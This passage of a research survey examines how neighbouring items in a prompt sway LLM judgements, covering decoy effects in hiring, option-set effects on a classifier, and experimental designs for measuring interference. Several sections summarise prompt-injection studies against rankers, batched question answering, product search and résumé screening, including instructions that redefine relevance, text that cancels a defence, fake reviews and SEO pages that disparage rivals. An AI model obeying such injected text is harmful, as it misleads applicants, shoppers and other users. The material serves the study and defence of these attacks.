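The economist Gérard Debreu soon pointed out a problem with near-copies. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to take the car or a red bus, and the bus company adds an identical blue bus. Luce's rule gives each of the three options a one-third chance, so the car's chance falls from a half to a third even though the choice between driving and taking a bus hasn't changed.

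Amos Tversky's theory of *elimination by aspects* (1972) avoids this. The chooser picks one feature, such as "leaves from my door", drops every option without it, and repeats this with another feature until one option is left. The two buses share every feature that matters, so the chooser keeps or drops them together until the end. The car is still chosen half the time, and each bus a quarter of the time.

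### Adding a paraphrase of the wrong answer

In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) used near-copies to test Jev, the commercial model that returns a probability for each option. Jev had to pick the right label for a text, such as the topic of a customer's message to a bank. They first offered Jev two labels, the right one and its strongest rival, and then added a paraphrase of the rival. They used 547 texts for which both original labels had received at least 5 percent of the probability in an earlier run.

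The right answer started at 0.656, which leaves 0.344 for the rival. If the paraphrase is as strong as the rival, Luce's rule predicts 0.656 / (0.656 + 0.344 + 0.344), or about 0.49, for the right answer.

| | Right answer | Rival | Paraphrase of the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the addition | 0.656 | 0.344 | |
| Luce's rule predicts | 0.488 | 0.256 | 0.256 |
| Elimination by aspects predicts | 0.656 | 0.172 | 0.172 |
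| Observed | 0.640 | 0.236 | 0.124 |

The right answer kept nearly all of its probability, as elimination by aspects predicts. But the rival's paraphrase got only about a third of their combined share on average, instead of half, although it scored higher than the original wording in a quarter of cases. For Jev, the paraphrase is a partial substitute, which fits neither theory exactly.

The odds of the right answer over the rival rose from 1.9 to 2.7, so independence of irrelevant alternatives fails. This can matter even if the top answer stays the same. Suppose a bank has a person check every message for which a second label scores above 0.3. The average rival would trigger a check before the new label was added, when it scored 0.344, but not afterwards, when it scored 0.236 and the new label scored 0.124.

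### Other added options

Rajput and colleagues also added labels that weren't paraphrases. The table gives the average change in the log-odds ln(P(A)/P(B)), where A is the right answer and B is the rival. Positive values favour the right answer, and a change of +0.10 raises the odds by about 10 percent.

| Added option | In last place | In first place |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of the rival | +0.360 | +0.572 |
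| Label similar to the rival | +0.099 | +0.179 |
| Label similar to the right answer | +0.008 | +0.104 |
| Random label from the same set | +0.034 | +0.053 |
| Unrelated topic | +0.046 | −0.009 |

A label similar to the rival takes probability from the rival, as similarity predicts. Attraction would have made the value negative. But similarity also predicts that a label resembling the right answer should hurt the right answer. It didn't, and when such a label came first, it even helped. The evidence for similarity in Jev therefore comes only from labels that resemble the rival.

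As with position curves, small averages can hide larger changes for individual texts. An unrelated topic took at most 0.1 percent of the probability, but it typically moved the log-odds up or down by 0.20 to 0.23, after correcting for variation between identical calls. On bank messages, adding one option changed the top answer in 5 to 6 percent of cases, or 15 percent if the option was a paraphrase, compared with 1 percent when an identical call was repeated.

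The shifts grow as the list gets longer. With unrelated labels as padding, the typical shift was 0.26 with four options, 0.68 with 32 and 1.02 with 255. A shift of about 1 could move a probability of 0.70 down to 0.46 or up to 0.86. On average, the longest list lowered the odds of the right answer, and accuracy fell from 85.3 to 81.4 percent. Padding with labels from the same set produced a smaller typical shift, 0.80 at 255 options. A threshold tuned on a short list of labels may therefore not work on a long one.

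Two other models help explain where the shifts come from. Kev-4B scores every option independently and then divides each score by the total, as in Luce's rule. An added option moved its log-odds by only 0.01 to 0.03, and a paraphrase of the rival took a large share from the right answer. When Qwen3.5-4B, an ordinary language model, had all the options in its prompt, one added option typically moved the log-odds by 0.70 to 1.10. Yet on average, a paraphrase barely changed the odds between the right answer and the rival. That average alone would suggest that the model follows Luce's rule, but its individual judgements were less stable than Jev's.

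Adding questions to a request, unlike adding options to a question, made no measurable difference. Up to 128 unrelated yes/no questions about the same text changed the average probability of the right answer by less than 0.001. Xie and Alanwar found that Jev's verdicts on comments change when 16 comments share a request, but those requests included the texts of the other comments, whereas the extra questions here added no new texts. Other texts in a request therefore seem to affect Jev's answers, but other questions do not. Asking one yes/no question per label also removed the effect of added options, though the answers were less accurate.

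Jev returns its answers in an unusual way, but other language models also violate independence. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested open and commercial models on six conditions that economists expect rational choices to meet, and all of them did worst on independence of irrelevant alternatives.

### Decoys in hiring and shopping

Attraction is a more serious departure from both Luce's rule and elimination by aspects. Under either theory, adding an option can never make an existing one more likely to win. This condition is called *regularity*, and a successful decoy violates it.

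Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, tested for attraction by asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to hire one of several candidates. For a nursing job, the candidates were described by their years of experience in two equally important skills:

| Candidate | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 years | 6 years |
| B | 6 years | 3 years |
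| C (decoy) | 2 years | 5 years |

Candidate C, the decoy, is worse than A on both skills but better than B at patient care. Neither A nor B is better overall, so adding C gives no reason to prefer A. The researchers ran every order of the candidates and averaged the results. Adding the decoy made the candidate in A's role more likely to win for all six jobs with GPT-3.5 and for five of six with GPT-4. The exception was a mechanical engineering job, where the effect appeared once the decoy had the same degree as the candidate it was meant to help.

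A warning that explained the decoy effect didn't reduce it on average. With GPT-4, the warning reduced or reversed the effect for two jobs and slightly increased it for others. The decoy's gender shouldn't matter, but with GPT-3.5 the decoy helped the better candidate mainly when the two had the same gender. With GPT-4, the decoy's gender had no consistent effect.

An earlier study of product choice is less clear. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) gave models two products, one cheaper and one better, and then added a decoy that was worse than one of them. They scored the effect as the share of choices for the product the decoy was meant to favour, minus that product's share without the decoy.

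| Model | Decoy favours the expensive product | Decoy favours the cheap product |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 davinci | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| text-davinci-002 | −0.13 | −0.08 |
| text-davinci-003 | −0.02 | +0.08 |
| T5 | +0.02 | −0.15 |
| Flan-T5 | −0.18 | +0.20 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.03 | −0.05 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | +0.24 | −0.03 |

Nine of the 14 scores are negative, but a model that picks at random would also score below zero. It would choose the favoured product half the time from two options and a third of the time from three, which gives a score of −0.17. The original GPT-3 scored almost exactly that. The negative scores therefore don't mean that the decoy usually repelled the models. The larger positive scores come from models trained to follow instructions, but so does the lowest score. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that such training tends to strengthen human-like biases, but their results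 support this less clearly for decoys than for the other biases they tested.

### Why the results differ

The hiring test added a decoy that was plainly worse than one candidate on the same two scales. Rajput and colleagues added labels that resembled other labels but weren't worse versions of them. Their results rule out attraction to similar labels in Jev, but not a decoy effect.

Valkanova and Yordanov varied the third candidate's qualifications across the whole range and found that its influence depended on them. When it was worse than both of the others, it had little influence. When it had one year of experience in one skill and eight in the other, GPT-4 tended to prefer A, whose qualifications then lay between those of the other two. This is known as the compromise effect, and it doesn't require a decoy that is worse in every respect.

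Other items can also influence the judgement more easily in some tasks than in others. In the hiring test, A and B are meant to tie, whereas a customer's message has one right label, which the model can often identify from the text. The candidates' years of experience also make it easy to see that one beats another. Real CVs are longer and harder to compare, so the effect might be weaker with them.

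The models also differ, since the decoy studies used general-purpose models from 2024 or earlier and Jev is a 2026 model built to return probabilities. No study here ran both kinds of test on the same model, so we can't predict from these results whether an applicant who submits a second, weaker CV would gain from the comparison or lose votes to the weaker CV.

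## Can one crafted item skew how the others are judged?

Most of the neighbours described so far were ordinary items. Applicants, sellers and students write the texts that a model judges, and some want to change the outcome. A *crafted item* is one written or altered for this purpose. It can raise its own position (*self-promotion*) or change how the model judges the other items (*contamination*). Many studies don't distinguish the two.

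Suppose a model scores five applicants between 0 and 1, and Eli alters his CV.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Eli | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 | Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev, Eli |
| Self-promotion | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.95 | Eli, Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev |
| Contaminated scores | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.95 | Eli, Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev |
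| Contaminated order | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.95 | Eli, Ben, Ana, Chloe, Dev |

With self-promotion, everyone else drops one place but keeps the same score. This can still do harm, because if three applicants get an interview, Chloe loses hers. With contaminated scores, the order is the same as with self-promotion, but Chloe and Dev now fall below a pass mark of 0.5. With a contaminated order, Ben overtakes Ana although neither of their applications changed.

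If the scores are probabilities that must add up to 1, Eli's rise automatically lowers everyone else's score, so contamination means a change in the odds between the other candidates. This can happen even if Eli gains nothing. For example, a decoy that never wins can still shift the choice between two other candidates.

### Instructions inside a passage

Most attack studies measure self-promotion. Zhang and colleagues showed that a client who controls the order of the list can promote an item without changing any text. Someone who writes a single item, however, can usually change only that item. That writer can use *instruction injection*, adding text that the model treats as a command instead of as content to judge.

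*The Ranking Blind Spot* (Qian, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested two kinds of instruction injected into passages that a model ranks. One kind gives the model a different task from finding the most relevant passage. The other keeps that task but redefines relevance to favour the altered passage. The model first judged unaltered passages, in pairs or in groups of four. The researchers then added the instruction to a passage that had not won and ran the model again. They counted a success if the altered passage now won, or if it came first when the model ordered a whole list.

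Yin, Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment and added more models in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (February 2026). The table gives the attack success rates they measured, in percent, on one collection of web searches, with up to 4,096 trials per cell.

| Model | Pairs, new task | Pairs, new criterion | Best of four, new task | Best of four, new criterion | List of four, new criterion |
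|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL (3B) | 4.4 | 3.0 | 6.3 | 5.3 | no valid output |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.6 | 3.3 | 73.0 | 70.6 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.7 | 8.0 | 87.2 | 83.8 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.9 | 95.4 | 90.0 | 96.3 | 97.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 99.1 | 70.9 | 94.9 | 90.5 | 99.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.0 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 100.0 | 99.8 |

For pairs and for the best of four, the new rates differed from the original ones by less than 6 points on average. The table leaves out lists with a replaced task because the original prompt for that case contained an error.

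Both papers conclude that larger and more capable models are generally easier to manipulate, perhaps because they are better at following instructions wherever they appear. The trend is fairly steady for Gemma 3 but not for Qwen3. Replacing the task worked on the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, in 99.9 percent of pairs, more often than on any larger Qwen3 model.

Flan-T5 is the clear exception. Averaged over the tests with pairs and sets, attacks succeeded 3 percent of the time on Flan-T5-XL, compared with 56 percent on Qwen3-1.7B and 46 percent on Gemma 3 4B. Flan-T5-XL also ranked better than both when it wasn't under attack, so poor ranking doesn't explain the difference. Yin and colleagues suggest that its encoder helps because it processes text in both directions. But Flan-T5 was also trained differently, and no experiment here separates the effects of training from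 those of architecture.

### How much damage one promoted passage can do

An attack can succeed often without making the ranking much worse, because the altered passage may be nearly as relevant as the one it displaces. To measure the effect on ranking quality, Yin and colleagues had 15 models rerank 100 passages per query and computed nDCG@10. The attack lowered the average from 0.658 to 0.295. The scores of the two Flan-T5 models and Gemma 3 1B hardly changed, though Gemma ranked badly even without an attack. The average for the other 12 models fell from 0.69 to 0.23, far below the 0.51 scored by the keyword search that had supplied the passages.

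Yin and colleagues added the instruction to every passage that human assessors had marked as irrelevant, so these figures don't measure the effect of one crafted item. A real attacker would have to know which passages those were and control all of them, which the researchers consider unlikely in practice.

If a single self-promoted passage is irrelevant and the others keep their order, its effect on nDCG@10 can be calculated. When a query has only one relevant passage and the model had ranked it first, pushing it to second lowers the score from 1 to 0.63. When the first ten passages are all equally relevant, putting an irrelevant one above them lowers the score from 1 to 0.78. One passage can therefore lower the score noticeably, but most of the collapse in the experiment must come from having so many altered passages at once.

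Attacks that succeed more often don't always harm the ranking more. On DBpedia, a collection of short texts about people, places and things, attacks succeeded more often than on the web searches but lowered nDCG@10 less, and it isn't clear why.

### Do the untouched candidates keep their order?

No study seems to have reported how altering one item changes the order of the other candidates, partly because researchers usually measure only how high the altered item ranks. *SCI-Defense* (2026) describes a typical set-up in which the attacker controls one of about ten candidates and succeeds if that candidate enters the top few places. Qian and colleagues and Yin and colleagues likewise count only whether the altered passage came first, although a model that ranks four passages also returns the order of the other three.

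*SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (2026) repeatedly edited one web page to promote a business in the recommendations of an assistant that reads web pages, and kept the other sources fixed. In one printed case with Claude Sonnet 5, the business moved from second place to first between two versions of the page, while its two rivals stayed in the same order. The page promoted its own business without skewing how the others ranked against each other, but this is only one case.

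The closest systematic evidence comes from Rajput and colleagues' tests of Jev, which added an option instead of altering one. Adding an unrelated label typically shifted the log-odds between two existing labels by about 0.2. A shift of that size reverses their order only if the weaker label already has at least 45 percent of their combined probability.

Such near-ties are common among difficult texts. Adding an unrelated label changed the top answer for roughly 15 percent of the customer messages where both original labels had been in contention, counting a message if its answer changed in at least one of two orderings. The unrelated label almost never won, so nearly all of these changes were reversals between the original two. Some of the changes were noise between calls. Nobody designed the unrelated labels to cause reversals, so the result doesn't show what a deliberate attempt could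 achieve.

When a model ranks a long list through a sliding window, a crafted item can also reorder the others without affecting how the model judges them. Suppose eight passages arrive in the order P1 to P8, and the model would rank them P7, P8, P1, P2, P3, P4, P5, P6. A window of four with a step of two produces this order. Now suppose someone alters P6 so that it beats every other passage.

| | Passages in the window | Order the model returns |
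|---|---|---|
| First window | P5, P6, P7, P8 | P6, P7, P8, P5 |
| Second window | P3, P4, P6, P7 | P6, P7, P3, P4 |
| Third window | P1, P2, P6, P7 | P6, P7, P1, P2 |

Only two passages move up from each window. P6 takes one of those places, so P8 stays behind, and the final order is P6, P7, P1, P2, P3, P4, P8, P5. P8 drops from second to seventh place, behind four passages that the model judges to be worse. A researcher who saw only the final ranking might conclude that P6 changed how the model judged P8, but P6 only took P8's place in the next window.

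### One malicious question in a batch

Contamination is much better documented when a model answers several people's questions in one prompt. *Efficient but Vulnerable*, the paper that identified "interference heads", introduced a benchmark for this. The benchmark grouped 200 maths problems and 200 reading questions into batches of five. One random question in each batch contained an added instruction aimed at all five answers. Half of the instructions called for unwanted content, such as advertising or a link, and the other half called for changes to the model's reasoning or final answers. Each of the 80 batches was tested with 100 instructions, for a total of 8,000 attacked batches.

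They also tested a defence in which an instruction at the start told the model to treat every question independently. In a further test, the malicious question included text meant to cancel that instruction. The success rates below are averages over both tasks and both kinds of attack. The accuracy figures are for maths problems, with attacks on the reasoning. They tested DeepSeek-R1 on only 100 batches.

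| Model | Success | Success with defence | Success with defence countered | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attacked | Accuracy, attacked with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 46.2% | 80.9% | 92.0% | 24.6% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.2% | 52.8% | 84.9% | 90.0% | 22.7% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.8% | 0.7% | 1.7% | 96.2% | 38.4% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75.8% | 55.4% | 67.0% | 88.2% | 25.2% | 56.3% |
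| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.0% | 49.1% | 58.0% | 78.4% | 20.1% | 50.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.8% | 57.6% | 61.8% | 85.0% | 27.1% | 32.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.8% | 85.7% | 91.5% | 96.0% | 15.5% | 38.7% |

The drop in accuracy is direct evidence of contamination. The malicious question is one of five, so an attack that spoiled only its answer could lower accuracy by at most 20 points. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 67 points, so it must also have got many of the other users' questions wrong.

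Much of this happens because the model follows the instruction. But attacks that only had the model add content also lowered accuracy, by 0.5 to 6 points on maths and 2 to 13 points on reading, even though their instructions didn't call for wrong answers. The researchers noticed this drop mainly when the model had to write the unwanted text before its answer.

The attack worked almost as well in larger batches. With ten questions instead of five, the success rate fell by about 4 percentage points for the two smallest models and by at most about 2 for the rest, so a single malicious question could affect more users. When the instruction asked for hate speech, the success rate fell to between 10 and 31 percent for every model except DeepSeek-R1, where it was 95 percent. The models sometimes refused to answer any question in the batch, which protects users from the offensive text but leaves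 the other questions unanswered.

The defence worked very well for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and poorly for most other models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also had the highest accuracy without an attack, so a capable model isn't necessarily vulnerable. These models all date from 2024 or early 2025, and the rates may be quite different for current ones.

The researchers also trained a simple classifier to detect attacked batches from the model's last-layer vector for the final token of the prompt. Its accuracy was about 98 percent for Llama 3.2 3B and 94 percent for Qwen2.5 7B on attack instructions included in its training data, and 92 to 93 percent on instructions that weren't. Attacks are presumably rare in practice, so even at 95 percent accuracy most alarms would be false. That might be tolerable, because the proposed response to an alarm is to process the questions one at a time, so a false alarm would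 lose only the savings from batching.

The benchmark covers answers to questions, and there seems to be no comparable test for grades or rankings. A student could put a similar instruction in an exam answer, and the model would process it in the same prompt as everyone else's work. Even without an instruction, a crafted answer could influence the other grades through its text or its verdict. But Xie and Alanwar usually changed all the neighbours' texts or many of their verdicts at once, so the size of the effect a single crafted answer could have is unknown.

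### Persuasion without instructions

A seller can also influence a model with ordinary marketing language, which is harder to ban than an injected command. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, had models choose between two products with matching prices, ratings and specifications, and added an extra sentence to one product. They measured the sentence's value as the price increase at which the model chose that product only half the time.

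At equal prices, GPT-4o chose headphones with a strong claim about sales in all 144 trials, and headphones with a neutral factual sentence almost every time. But the sales claim offset a price increase of about 13 percent, or $17 on a $130 pair, while the neutral sentence offset only 2 percent. When two items are otherwise equal, a very weak cue can decide every choice, so a success rate near 100 percent doesn't show that the cue is strong.

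The next table gives the price increases for three kinds of claim about headphones. The last column shows how often the model chose the more expensive of two identical products when their prices differed by 10 percent.

| Model | Very high sales | Expert endorsement | Low stock | Chose the dearer identical product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.4% | 19.8% | 1.6% | 1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.0% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 35% |
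| Claude Sonnet | 8.0% | 1.6% | 0% | 1% |
| Claude Haiku | 8.7% | 4.0% | 0% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.1% | 14.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Jev | 15.4% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0% |

A high figure can mean that the claim is persuasive or that price has little effect on the model's choices. Amazon's Nova Micro, which isn't in the table, kept choosing the product with the sales claim even at more than double the price, but it also chose the more expensive of two identical products 44 percent of the time. Responding to such a claim isn't always a mistake, because high sales, if the claim is true, may be a reasonable sign of quality.

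Claims can also fail or backfire. An endorsement by experts from the wrong field was worth only 2 percent to GPT-4o, and Jev never chose the product that carried it, even at the same price. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) added persuasive text to an unknown brand and left its established rival's description neutral. With Claude as the judge, the unknown brand won 13.8 percent of the time with a subtle appeal to authority, 55.0 percent with a moderate one and 8.8 percent with an aggressive one. The models largely ignored claims of scarcity but tended to treat invented clinical evidence as real.

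Testing for contamination takes at least three items, because a crafted item can disturb the order of the others only if there are at least two of them. In a choice between two products, any gain for one is a loss for the other, so the choice can't reveal contamination.

Some attacks target a competitor directly. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) showed that web pages written for language models could raise a seller's recommendation rate enough for unknown providers to compete with reputable brands. Buecheler and colleagues note that such pages could also make commercial search assistants discredit rival products. This is contamination in the strict sense, because the attacker changes the verdict on a product whose page they can't edit. When many sellers used such pages, recommendation rates fell for all of them, but each seller still had a reason to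 continue, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

Decoys, like the weaker candidates in the hiring tests, need no instruction or persuasive claim. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulated a market in which an AI agent shops for consumers. Decoys alone did essentially no harm, while a preference for products in certain positions reduced consumers' gains by 29 percent. But the simulated agent follows a formula with biases of an assumed size, so the result follows from those assumptions and doesn't show how actual models respond to decoys.

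### Does the crafted item reach the prompt?

A crafted item can affect the others only if it shares a prompt with them. In a search system, the item must first pass a retrieval stage, but many attack studies skip that stage and put the item straight into the model's prompt.

In May 2026, *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues) tested seven attacks on a complete product search system. Keyword or embedding search retrieved ten products, Qwen3-8B reordered them and kept the top five, and the same model then recommended three. For each of 200 queries per search method, the researchers altered the product that had originally come tenth after reordering, which would not have reached the final stage without an attack.

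The table averages the two search methods. The last column gives the result when the altered product was guaranteed a place among the ten retrieved.

| Kind of added text | Retrieved | Kept after reordering | Recommended | Recommended if retrieval is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction | 59% | 21% | 15% | 44% |
| Imitation customer reviews | 92% | 61% | 47% | 55% |
| Imitation reasoning | 95% | 68% | 54% | 50% |
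| Other text written by a model | 88% | 43% | 40% | 57% |
| Optimised strings of tokens (three methods) | 75% | 4% | 1% | 2% |

In a more realistic system, where the product had to pass retrieval first, the direct instruction, which redefined relevance, lost most of its effect, mainly because the added text made the product a poorer match for the query. Imitation reviews and imitation reasoning kept much more of their effect, and the imitation reasoning even worked slightly better than it had without retrieval.

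The weak result for optimised strings contrasts with earlier findings on one of the three methods. In *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2025) reported that products with the added text had average ranks between 2.4 and 5.3 on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They compared these with 5.5, the average rank in a list of ten, but didn't measure how the same products ranked without the text. In the tests by Yin and colleagues, products that started in tenth place reached only about ninth with this method, even when they were guaranteed to be retrieved. The two studies used different models and products, so the earlier result isn't necessarily wrong, but without a measured baseline it is hard to tell how much of it the attack caused.

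Detection also depends on the kind of text. An existing filter, Prompt Guard 2, caught the direct instructions well but missed nearly all the imitation reviews and reasoning. After further training on examples from 104 queries, it detected all seven kinds, but when one product in ten was altered, about 29 percent of the products it flagged had not been altered. The training and test examples used the same seven kinds of attack, so the filter might miss a new kind. The study also used only one language model and left out customer ratings and sales history, which a seller can't easily fake and which might make a real shop harder to manipulate.

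Retrieval can't filter out a crafted item when every item goes to the model anyway, as in grading student answers or moderating comments. If the system judges items in batches, the crafted item is certain to share a prompt with someone else's work.

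## Which experiments isolate the influence of one item on the others?

Testing whether Eli's crafted CV changes how a model judges Ana requires two prompts that are identical except for Eli's CV. Few experiments make this comparison. Most change several items at once, or change one item and measure only that item's own rank or grade.

### The no-interference assumption

Researchers running a drug trial usually assume that treating one patient doesn't affect another's health. Statisticians call this assumption *no interference*. It is reasonable for a headache pill but not for a vaccine, which can also protect people who never receive it.

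For items in a prompt, let zᵢ be 1 if someone has altered item i and 0 if not, and let Yᵢ be the verdict on item i. No interference then means

Yᵢ(z₁, z₂, …, zₙ) = Yᵢ(zᵢ)

so only the item's own alteration matters. Xie and Alanwar point out that separability includes this assumption, for which they cite Hudgens and Halloran (2008), and is stricter, because it also rules out any effect of the item's own slot. Contamination is a form of interference, since altering Eli's CV changes the verdict on Ana's.

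If items in a prompt can affect one another's scores, the unaltered ones are a poor control group for the altered one. Suppose adding a crafted sentence to Eli's CV raises his score by 0.30 and lowers everyone else's by 0.10. A comparison within the prompt would show Eli gaining 0.40 on the others, which overstates his own gain and hides their loss. The better control is the same prompt with Eli's original CV.

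In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026), Baxi, Xu and colleagues had a model rank ten résumés with and without an added sentence in one of them. When all ten candidates were equally qualified, adding "This is an exceptionally well-qualified candidate" moved that résumé up 4.2 places on average with DeepSeek-V3.2. Ten ranks always add up to 55, so the other nine résumés must have fallen by just under half a place on average, even if the model's assessment of them didn't change. Baxi and colleagues list spillover on the other candidates among the outcomes they didn't model.

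One could measure the altered résumé's influence on the other nine by deleting it from both rankings and comparing the order of the rest. We would learn little from this when the nine are equally good, but we might learn more from the mixed pool that Baxi and colleagues also ran, where half the candidates had ten years of experience and half had five.

### What each design can show

The table compares nine designs from the point of view of one target item, such as Ana's CV.

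| Design | Held fixed | Varied | Can show | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated identical calls | Everything | Nothing | Random and numerical noise | Any effect of the prompt |
| Renamed labels | Items, slots and order | The labels | How much a trivial change alters verdicts | Influence of other items |
| Same items, reordered | Membership | Neighbour order and usually slot | Dependence on order | Effect of which items are present |
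| Fixed slot, new neighbours | Target and slot | Membership and neighbour order | Combined influence of the neighbours | Effect of membership alone |
| New random batch | Target | Slot, order and membership | How often ordinary batching changes decisions | Which of the three is responsible |
| Identical targets, different openings | Targets and their slots | Quality of the earlier items | Direction of the influence | Without a neutral opening, which opening moved the scores |
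| One item added or removed | All other items | Presence of one item | Effect of that item on the rest | Whether its content or the longer list is responsible |
| Edit inside a generation | Everything but the edited part | Earlier verdicts or neighbours' texts | Which channel carries the influence | Effects in text the model would write itself |
| Masked model as control | Items and orders | Whether items can attend to one another | Whether the test finds influence where there should be none | How strongly an ordinary model reacts |

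Subtracting one design's result from another's can isolate an effect that neither design measures alone. Xie and Alanwar used this method to estimate the effect of membership, as did Huang and colleagues. Both calculations give the influence of the neighbours as a group, so one strong neighbour could produce the same figure as 24 weak ones.

Comparing batches that open with different passages comes closer to isolating the effect of particular items, because the experimenter chooses the quality of those passages. In the test by Chen and colleagues, one batch opened with relevant passages and another with irrelevant ones. A third batch that opened with passages of the same grade as the targets would have shown which of the two openings moved the scores.

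Adding one item comes even closer to isolating that item's influence. Rajput and colleagues added one label to a pair and tested all six orders of the three labels. But adding an item also makes the list longer and can move the others to new positions. Replacing an item with another of the same length avoids both problems.

A masked model, in which items cannot attend to one another, is mainly useful for checking the experiment itself. When Bito and colleagues blocked attention between films and gave them all the same position numbers, shuffling had almost no effect on the rankings. If an experiment showed strong influence between items in such a model, the experiment would probably be flawed. Zhang and colleagues ran this kind of check with an order-invariant ranker, and Rajput and colleagues used Kev-4B, which scores each option separately.

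To isolate the items from one another, the attention mask has to apply to the verdicts as well as the items. Xie and Alanwar note that in several masked designs, the text generated after the items can still attend to all of them. Masking may also change how well a model ranks, so the difference between a masked and an ordinary model may reflect more than interference.

### Noise floors

Some verdicts change even when the prompt stays the same. In one of Rajput and colleagues' experiments, three identical calls to Jev did not all return the same probabilities for 39.5 percent of the texts. Researchers who compare two prompts by running each one once would attribute this variation to whatever differs between the prompts.

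Repeating the call measures random variation, but not how the model reacts to trivial edits. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 gave a different answer to 14.9 percent of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence, 14.1 percent of the answers changed. The difference between the two rates was too small to distinguish from chance, so the 14.9 percent alone doesn't show gender bias.

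Every edit to a text changes both its meaning and its surface form. Adding a boast to Eli's CV also adds words, moves the later CVs further down the prompt, and may change the tone. To attribute the result to the boast, we have to assume that the other changes don't matter. This resembles what epidemiologists call *treatment variation irrelevance*, the assumption that every way of giving a treatment has the same effect.

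Yang and colleagues therefore compare each edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of tokens, usually within half a percentage point. They used this comparison to recheck a study reporting that medical advice from language models depends on the patient's gender and writing style. Only 5 of their 120 tests were significant, and chance alone would produce about six at the usual 5 percent level. The method did find a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies, so it doesn't erase every effect.

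The noise floor should be measured with the same kind of prompt as the main result. In Xie and Alanwar's earlier sample of comments, renaming the label changed 0.9 to 3.2 percent of the five main models' decisions when they judged comments one at a time. In batches of 25, the most disruptive trivial change altered 4.4 to 6.5 percent of decisions on comments. The two ranges come from different samples, and the second is the highest of three checks, but they suggest that a noise floor measured on single items would be too low for batches.

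The noise floor, or how much verdicts vary between repeated runs, also has to use the same unit as the result. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) tests whether a model's verdict on one grading criterion depends on the other criteria in the prompt. It has the model judge criteria separately and together, varies their number and order, and adds criteria from unrelated conversations. With Qwen3-32B, only 36 percent of medical conversations got the same verdict on every criterion in separate and joint judging. Repeated runs agreed at least 98 percent of the time.

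Despite the large gap between 36 and 98 percent, 88.7 percent of the individual verdicts were the same. If each verdict independently has an 88.7 percent chance of staying the same, all ten in a conversation will do so only 30 percent of the time (0.887¹⁰). Complete agreement can therefore be rare even when fairly few verdicts change. If the 98 percent refers to individual verdicts, it should be compared with 88.7 percent rather than 36 percent.

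### The squared-excess estimator

Subtracting the noise is less simple than it looks, because noise can make a shift look larger but can't make its size negative. Rajput and colleagues solve this by measuring every set of options twice. For each text, they calculate

y = Δ² − (n₃² + n₂²) / 2

Δ is the observed shift in the log-odds when a third option is added to the first two. n₃ is the difference between two runs of the same measurement with three options, and n₂ is the same difference with two options.

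We can model each measurement as a true value plus a random error, with variance σ₃² for three options and σ₂² for two. The observed shift contains one error of each kind, so on average its square exceeds the true squared shift by σ₃² + σ₂². Each repeat difference contains two errors of the same kind, so its square averages 2σ₃² for three options and 2σ₂² for two. Half the sum of these averages is σ₃² + σ₂², so subtracting it removes the excess.

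Suppose the third option has no true effect but raises the standard deviation of the measurement noise from 0.1 to 0.2. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the observed shift has an average size of 0.18, while two identical measurements with two options differ by 0.11 on average. Subtracting the second average from the first suggests an effect of 0.07 that doesn't exist. The estimator gives 0.05 − (0.08 + 0.02)/2 = 0. In Rajput and colleagues' simulations without a true shift, the estimator also averaged zero, while simply subtracting absolute values gave results that were too high.

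Because y can be negative for a single text, one averages it over many texts before taking the square root. The noise for an unrelated label was 0.15 to 0.17, so without the correction the typical shift of 0.20 to 0.23 would have appeared to be 0.25 to 0.29.

The same formula works for yes-or-no decisions coded as 1 or 0, because the squared difference is 1 when the decision flips and 0 when it doesn't. If the calls are independent, subtracting the average of the two repeat flip rates from the flip rate between conditions gives the average squared change in the probability of a "yes".

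Repeating a call helps little if the model always returns the same answer to the same prompt. The estimator then subtracts nothing, and the result still includes the effect of trivial wording differences. Two wordings of each version can replace the two identical calls, provided the wordings differ only in ways that shouldn't matter.

### Positions, clusters and rules fixed in advance

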